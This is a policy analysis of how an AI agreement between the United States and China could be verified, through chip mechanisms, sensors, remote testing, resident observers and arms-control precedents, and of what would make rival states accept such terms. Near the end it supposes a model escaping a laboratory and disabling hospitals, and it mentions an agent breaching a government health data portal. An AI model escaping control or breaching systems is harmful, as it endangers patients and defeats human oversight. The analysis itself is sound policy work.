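*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, sorts verification methods into six largely independent layers. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Governments could start using the human layers fairly quickly. A state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

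Security features inside chips would give the clearest view of what the chips compute, but they are the hardest to trust. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Engineers often cannot repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can go onto existing chips, but the strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips, and sensors have a margin of error that could let a small project go undetected.

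The six layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they might miss misuse of a 300-chip laboratory. But a small site is much easier to equip. Precise monitoring might require a device for every chip, which would mean millions worldwide but only 300 at a capped site.

### Equipment in the host's hands

Even with perfect equipment, the engineer could monitor only the machines it is connected to. The laboratory could keep another copy of the model on a server down the hall, which she could not inspect, and undeclared machines elsewhere would be even harder for her to detect. The host also controls the building where the equipment stands, so it could swap chips, tamper with a sensor, or cut the line and blame a power failure. From Washington, she could not determine whether a lost connection was accidental or a violation.

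Scher and colleagues similarly expect that chip owners could exploit weaknesses in current remote monitoring technology to bypass it. Article VII of their draft therefore requires continuous on-site verification, which could involve inspectors, cameras, sensors and reruns. If the technical body could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state that feared getting caught. They think engineers could fit such mechanisms to existing chips in one to two years, provided governments were already tracking the chips.

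The article partly undermines this caution by allowing sensitive facilities more automated methods and less physical access for foreigners. A declared laboratory would surely qualify as sensitive, so it might end up with the monitoring that Scher and colleagues trust least. The treaty should not extend this concession to declared laboratories.

Nuclear inspectors already supplement their visits with equipment. The IAEA has cameras, seals, and about 400 radiation and other sensors, and it collects more than a million pieces of encrypted data. A camera can record a storage pool all night, but an inspector still has to check that nobody has moved the camera or opened its case.

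Iran has shown how much such equipment depends on the host's cooperation. In February 2021 it stopped giving the agency recordings from cameras it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, though it left the cameras running. In June 2022 it removed 27 of them. Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared nuclear sites, but the agency could no longer work out how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime. A treaty on AI could reduce this danger by suspending the exemption whenever the data stopped for more than a few hours, unless someone on site confirmed that the chips were off.

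### Whether remote access counts as an export

Remote access does not necessarily avoid export law. If an American laboratory let an examiner in Beijing read controlled technology on its server, the information would leave the country, which is an ordinary export and not just a deemed one. If he instead sent questions to an enclave in the United States and got back only a score, he would probably receive no controlled technology. China's data regulator also treats viewing from abroad as a transfer abroad, even if the files stay on a Chinese server.

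The examiner would also be using American chips that he might not be allowed to buy. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that for nearly 20 years, cloud companies have understood that providing computing power is not an export. On 12 January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to change this. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the bill would let the government extend export controls to remote use that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. At the end of July the bill was still moving through Congress, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as lawful for users in China to access advanced chips remotely.

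Congress may also act through the yearly defence bill. The Senate's version includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more oversight of chip exports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions to it on Chinese access to American chips through data centres abroad. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still pushing that month for stricter chip controls in the final bill. Bills not passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though members can reintroduce them.

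Such provisions could affect a trusted cluster even in a neutral country. If the United States and China put Nvidia chips in Singapore for joint tests, Chinese examiners would be using American chips through a data centre abroad, which is the use the provisions target. An exception for treaty verification would solve the problem, and Congress could add it more easily before the text is final.

### Combining remote specialists with people on site

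The best arrangement for a declared laboratory would be a small resident team that looks after the equipment, with specialists who run the tests and reruns remotely. The residents would count chips, check seals, supervise the reference recordings and inspect unlisted rooms. Most of them would need to know more about hardware than about training methods, so they would be easier to recruit and would have less to reveal if they spied. At least one should still be able to read training code and talk to the researchers, because sensors can't detect a change of plan made in conversation.

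| | Remote access alone | Resident observers alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence gained | Test scores, reruns and chip use, on connected machines only | Code, records, conversations and a view of the rooms | All of these, with people to check the equipment |
| Secrets exposed | Few if only scores leave, more if examiners study internals or code | Training methods and the laboratory's informal knowledge | Fewer than with residents alone, if most residents only look after equipment |
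| Speed | Probably hours for a routine test, after months of preparation | Same-day answers on site, after months of vetting | Slowest to set up, fastest at resolving an alarm |
| Cost | Little extra computing, but much legal and engineering work | Several scarce experts living abroad | Highest at first, though with fewer experts abroad |
| Dependence on the host | High, because the host holds the machines and the line | Moderate, because the host controls rooms, records and visas | Lowest, though the host can still expel people and cut the line |

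## Whether rival states would accept these arrangements

Remote specialists and resident staff can start work only if both governments agree to the terms. Each government would weigh what it stands to learn about its rival against what it would give up, and the two could judge the same terms very differently.

### The bargain for a leader and a follower

A government has reason to exchange laboratory access with a rival if

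A > S + F

where A is the value of the extra assurance it gets about the rival, S is the cost of the secrets it loses, and F is the cost of the freedom of action it gives up. Suppose both governments measure all three in months of AI progress, so that A is the number of months a government would sacrifice to know that its rival's declared laboratory was keeping the rules.

Suppose two countries are offered an exchange of equal numbers of observers with equal access. The leading country values the assurance it would gain as much as four months of progress. But the follower's observers would learn methods that reduce the leader's advantage by five months, and inspections would slow the leader's research by another month. The leader refuses because it would lose six months in total. The follower also values the assurance at four months and expects a one-month delay, but its laboratory has few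 methods that the leader doesn't already know. Revealing them would set it back only one more month, so it accepts.

| Case | A | S | F | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, full access | 4 | 5 | 1 | Refuses, because 4 < 6 |
| Follower, full access | 4 | 1 | 1 | Accepts, because 4 > 2 |
| Leader, managed access | 3 | 1 | 1 | Accepts, because 3 > 2 |
| Follower, if the treaty keeps it in second place | 4 | 1 | 4 | Refuses, because 4 < 5 |

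The inequality leaves out what the follower's observers would learn, and that knowledge makes the exchange even better for the follower. The leader would notice this, and the follower's enthusiasm would make the leader more suspicious. Managed access could still make the deal workable if it protected the leader's methods without hiding too much from the observers.

A state that is behind can have its own reasons to refuse. If the treaty's limits would stop it from ever catching up, it gives up much more freedom than the leader does. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan partly for this reason. A weak country may also want to hide its weakness. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet long-range missiles when he had only a handful, and foreign inspectors would have exposed him.

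These numbers are invented, and no government could measure the real ones this precisely. A realistic value for A may be quite low, because a clean report on one laboratory is weak evidence that there is no hidden programme elsewhere. S and F would then have to be even lower.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States is ahead in AI, but not decisively. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Washington therefore has a lead to protect, and Beijing has reason to avoid limits that would make that lead permanent.

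The US and China agreed to set up an AI dialogue after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first round in New York, where Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents on 20 September. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips. China's Commerce Ministry counts this round as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* by the state broadcaster 央视新闻.

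After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

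An incident channel is much easier to accept than an observer, because each government decides what to tell the other. Even so, little of the channel seemed to be in place two months later. As of 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. He suggested that technical staff at the existing AI safety institutes could run the channel.

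Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. A Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, says the Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

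The promised round of the AI dialogue was separate from the Shenzhen meeting. Both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News. The latest public reports, from late November, do not record that the round took place or produced anything.

Neither government appears to have publicly proposed resident observers or a joint laboratory. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, but as a forum for governance and development, not a place for dangerous experiments. The plans for foreign auditors and shared laboratories all come from researchers and think tanks.

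### What the two sides say they could accept

Trump has made mixed public statements about regulating AI. VOA reports that in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but also said that people had to watch the technology carefully. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government with that aim would be very reluctant to share its training methods.

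The political risk of espionage would also make an American president hesitate. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes how Nvidia's chief executive resigned over an alleged Chinese spy shortly before the meeting. So soon after such a scandal, few members of Congress would want to defend letting Chinese engineers read American training code.

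McGuire said the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. If he is right, any arrangement that requires foreigners in a laboratory is not feasible for now.

China's government objects most openly to being shut out. When a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry on 16 November about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains, the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, rejected closed and exclusive circles in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service). Beijing would presumably say the same of an international laboratory that the United States built with its allies. But wanting to be included does not mean that Beijing is offering to open Chinese laboratories.

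Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute with ties to the Ministry of State Security. He believes countries can cooperate on AI safety without sharing model parameters (the weights) or core technologies. This position would allow incident reports, common test methods and perhaps sealed tests that release only a score. It would probably rule out an observer who reads the training code, and it would certainly rule out a mixed team that writes it. American officials could easily take the same position, so it may be the limit of what either side would accept today.

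Dario Amodei of Anthropic favors placing outside evaluators in American companies before seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a coalition of democracies build a lead in AI and then offer other countries a share of its benefits in return for supporting the coalition's strategy. China would have to accept second place under this plan, and it would need a large share of the benefits to agree.

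*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) says binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible at present. Sheehan recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer out of self-interest and tells the other about its methods. He accepts that testing for a dangerous ability can come close to building it, so he would share techniques that add far more to safety than to capability. His example is a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which he would want even an adversary to adopt.

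Sheehan does not expect the two sides to trust each other. American officials need not believe China when it says it takes a risk seriously, but a few hours of detailed questions will usually show them whether the Chinese experts have thought about the problem. The exchange is useful and requires revealing few secrets. Such questioning cannot replace verification, because a government can understand a risk well and still decide to take it. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough as the technology advances.

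### Inspectors at the factory gate

Rival states have accepted resident inspectors before. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. For thirteen years, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, could keep the same number at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile.

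The Americans chose Votkinsk because the plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled a similar missile with a longer range, the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Their first stages were so alike that a canister labelled as an SS-25 could have held an SS-20.

The inspectors worked at the gate and along the fence. They could measure, weigh and look inside any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Up to eight times a year, they could have a missile canister opened. They could also image part of a missile inside a closed canister with an X-ray machine called CargoScan. They could not enter the workshops, read design documents or question the engineers.

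Even this limited access led to a dispute. In March 1990, while the two sides were still arguing over how to operate CargoScan, the Soviets shipped several missiles out of Votkinsk before the Americans could X-ray them. The governments settled the dispute within weeks, mainly because neither wanted to lose the treaty over it.

The INF inspectors provided a good deal of assurance while exposing very few secrets. The banned missile was more than 16 metres long and had to leave the factory through a gate. Inspectors at an AI laboratory could similarly count the chips going in and out, but they could not detect a training method that an engineer had memorised. The INF precedent therefore supports using resident staff to look after chips, seals and sensors, but it offers much less evidence about whether a great power would let a rival's engineer read its code.

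Votkinsk also shows how equal terms can become unequal. Under a later treaty, START, American inspectors stayed at the plant until December 2009. Russia was still making mobile missiles there, but the United States was no longer making any, so Russia had no inspectors at an American plant. Russian officials considered this unfair. The next treaty, New START, dropped resident monitoring at factories. If one country stopped doing exempt AI research, or moved it into a form that its rival had no right to inspect, the other would soon make the same complaint.

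The inspectors at the Votkinsk gate could monitor only that factory. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty. A different company had developed the missile, so inspectors at Votkinsk would not have seen it even if they had still been there.

### Joint centres that were never built

In the early 1980s, several Americans proposed a crisis centre where American and Soviet officers would work side by side. The officers would exchange information about a suspicious explosion or a missing weapon before either government acted rashly. William Ury and Richard Smoke, who studied crisis negotiation at Harvard, made one of the best-known proposals in 1984.

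Officials worried that Soviet officers in a shared centre would learn how the United States collected information, or would feed it false reports. They also did not want a committee of officers to come between the two leaders in an emergency. The agreement of September 1987 therefore created two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in Washington and one in Moscow, each with its own national staff and a direct link between them. They opened in 1988 and later carried thousands of routine notices under arms control treaties. Much of the benefit survived without joint staffing because the centres passed on messages that each government had already decided to send. The incident channel of 2026 looks like a successor to these centres.

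A later plan for a joint centre got much further. In January 1995, Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. In 1998, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share data from their warning systems. Officers from the two countries first tried this at an air force base in Colorado, where about 20 Russians worked beside Americans for a few weeks around New Year 2000, in case the date change caused computer failures. In June 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum on a permanent centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would be on duty around the clock.

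The Moscow centre never opened. The two governments argued over taxes on the equipment and over who would pay if an accident caused damage. By the time these questions might have been settled, the governments had fallen out over missile defence and NATO expansion. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised in 2009 to revive the project, also without result.

The centre probably failed because neither country needed it. Each already had its own warning system, and no treaty depended on the centre, so no president had to spend political effort on a tax dispute. Secrecy is a less likely explanation, since both governments had agreed to filter the data before sharing it, and the trial in Colorado had worked. That trial, by contrast, had a fixed date and addressed a specific fear. The INF inspectors were even more important, because the US Senate would have been reluctant to approve a missile ban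 that nobody could check.

An AI agreement should therefore make something both countries want depend on access. For example, it could suspend the exemption whenever an observer's post is empty, so that the host's own scientists would press their government to settle visa and tax problems. Without such a condition, a joint centre for AI safety could easily fail, as the joint centre in Moscow did. The negotiators should also deal with taxes, insurance and liability before the signing ceremony, while both leaders still want a success.

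### Terms that could make a deal easier

The obvious starting point is for each side to observe the other, because no American president could defend an agreement in which only Americans were watched. But even with equal numbers of observers, one side may stand to lose more than the other. The parties could compare these potential losses and adjust observers' access accordingly, for example by letting the leading state limit the work at its declared site to published methods.

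Neutral staff would reduce the leader's loss, because fewer secrets would reach the rival. Suppose Swiss or Singaporean inspectors cut that loss from five months to two. The leader might trust their reports less than those of its own engineers, so the value of the assurance would fall from four months to three. The leader would then be indifferent instead of clearly refusing, because the three months of assurance would equal the two months lost through secrets plus one month of other losses. The improvement is modest, and it would disappear if the inspectors lacked the skill to recognise a diverted experiment.

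Rivals may also disagree about who is neutral. After the Korean War, a commission from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia inspected ports where new weapons might arrive. Each side had nominated two of the four countries. The American-led United Nations Command accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of spying and obstruction, and in 1956 it ended the commission's inspections in South Korea. An AI treaty could avoid part of this problem by requiring both sides to approve every inspector.

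With a neutral host such as Singapore, an engineer would not have to fear arrest by the rival state's security services, and neither great power could lock the other out of the building. But a Chinese researcher could still learn an American method there, and a joint cluster of American chips would still need an exception from export rules. AsiaOne reports that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

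Narrow subjects are easier to agree on than broad ones. George Chen, a consultant, told The Straits Times that the two governments may want to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. The AI talks have similarly left out chips and started with incidents. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic short-term aim is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

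After cooperating on incidents, the two countries could jointly test models whose weights anyone can download. These tests would reveal almost nothing about either country's best systems, but the staff would still have to solve practical problems such as what counts as a failed test. Sealed tests of unpublished models could come later. Letting observers read training code would first require a treaty, and a mixed team or a single international laboratory would require much more trust than either government has. The two countries might not move from one stage to the next, and Russia left the Moscow science centre without moving to a further stage.

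Company consent matters most in the United States, where private firms own the leading models. A firm would bear much of the risk of leaked secrets, while the government would get the assurance about China. The firm's managers might therefore refuse terms that were good for the country. Hercules, the private company that owned the American plant inspected under the INF Treaty, depended on military contracts and so had good reason to cooperate. AI companies sell mostly to other customers, so the government would have to give them another reason to agree. It could pay for the inspections, compensate a firm for a proven leak, or let only consenting firms do exempt research.

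Chinese firms also have secrets to lose, but their government can put much more pressure on them. This difference could become an obstacle to agreement. An American negotiator might be unable to promise access to a company's best model, and the Chinese side might mistake an honest explanation for an excuse.

Benefits for the weaker party add a term, B, to the inequality, which becomes A + B > S + F. For the follower that refused to stay in second place, the assurance was worth four months and the drawbacks five, so it would accept the arrangement if the benefits were worth more than one month. These benefits could be safety methods, medical discoveries or computing power.

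China has sought chips more often than any other benefit, and Sheehan strongly opposes trading them for safety. He argues that a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly, and that the United States should walk away if concessions on chips are all that Chinese officials want. His argument is convincing for voluntary exchanges of good practice. It is weaker against a treaty with inspections, because arms control treaties don't require enthusiasm and inspectors could check whether the reluctant party had complied.

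Chips may also be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume. Bessent said China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy with a licence, because it is trying to build its own. A smaller offer, such as 300 H100s for a capped laboratory, might be more useful. At about $30,000 per chip, it would cost $9 million, and the United States would know exactly how many chips it had supplied. China might prefer its own chips for fear of a backdoor, in which case the offer would cost nothing.

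Any benefit promised to a rival state has to arrive on time. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The oil often came late, and the builders never finished the reactors. Meanwhile, North Korea was seeking another route to a bomb through enriched uranium. The deal collapsed after the United States confronted North Korea about this in 2002, and each side could point to the other's failure to keep the agreement.

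### Whether a serious accident would change the calculation

A disaster could make both governments value assurance more. Suppose a model escaped from a Chinese safety laboratory and shut down hospitals in several countries. The American government might then value knowledge of that laboratory at seven months of its lead instead of four. If full access still meant giving up six months, it would accept the arrangement it had previously refused.

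Rival states have sometimes reached agreements soon after a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped produce a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects something similar with military AI. He told VOA that deadly mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

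One reason to doubt that rival states would accept these arrangements is what governments did after those disasters. Neither the hotline nor the Chernobyl conventions require any state to admit foreign inspectors. They resemble the incident channel that the United States and China have already agreed to create. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was alarming, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. Yet two months after the attack, the United States proposed an alert system that did not cover laboratory access.

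An accident can also give states more reason for secrecy. A government embarrassed by its own laboratory may want to hide the details, and its rival may suspect an attack. When Covid-19 spread from Wuhan in 2020, the United States and China blamed each other. World Health Organization investigators reached the city a year later, and China withheld some of the raw data they requested on early patients. If an AI accident raised the leader's gain in assurance from four months to seven but also raised its loss from exposed secrets from five months to eight, it would still refuse, because the loss would still exceed the gain.

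Whether an accident would make rival states more willing to accept these arrangements would depend largely on whose laboratory failed and how clear the cause was. A well-documented accident that harmed both countries would help most, while one that harmed only the rival, or that might have been sabotage, could end even existing talks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, speaking to VOA, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, but it may not be clear in the first days which has occurred.

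Preparation could also affect whether states accept these arrangements. The Chernobyl conventions came quickly partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on notification and assistance in 1984 and 1985. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a related case for American and Chinese officials to talk regularly before a crisis. Negotiators could draft the terms for resident observers now, including the lists of rooms and records, even if neither government would sign them. Public demand for action after an accident would last only a few months, and leaders would be more likely to accept observers in that time if the text was ready.
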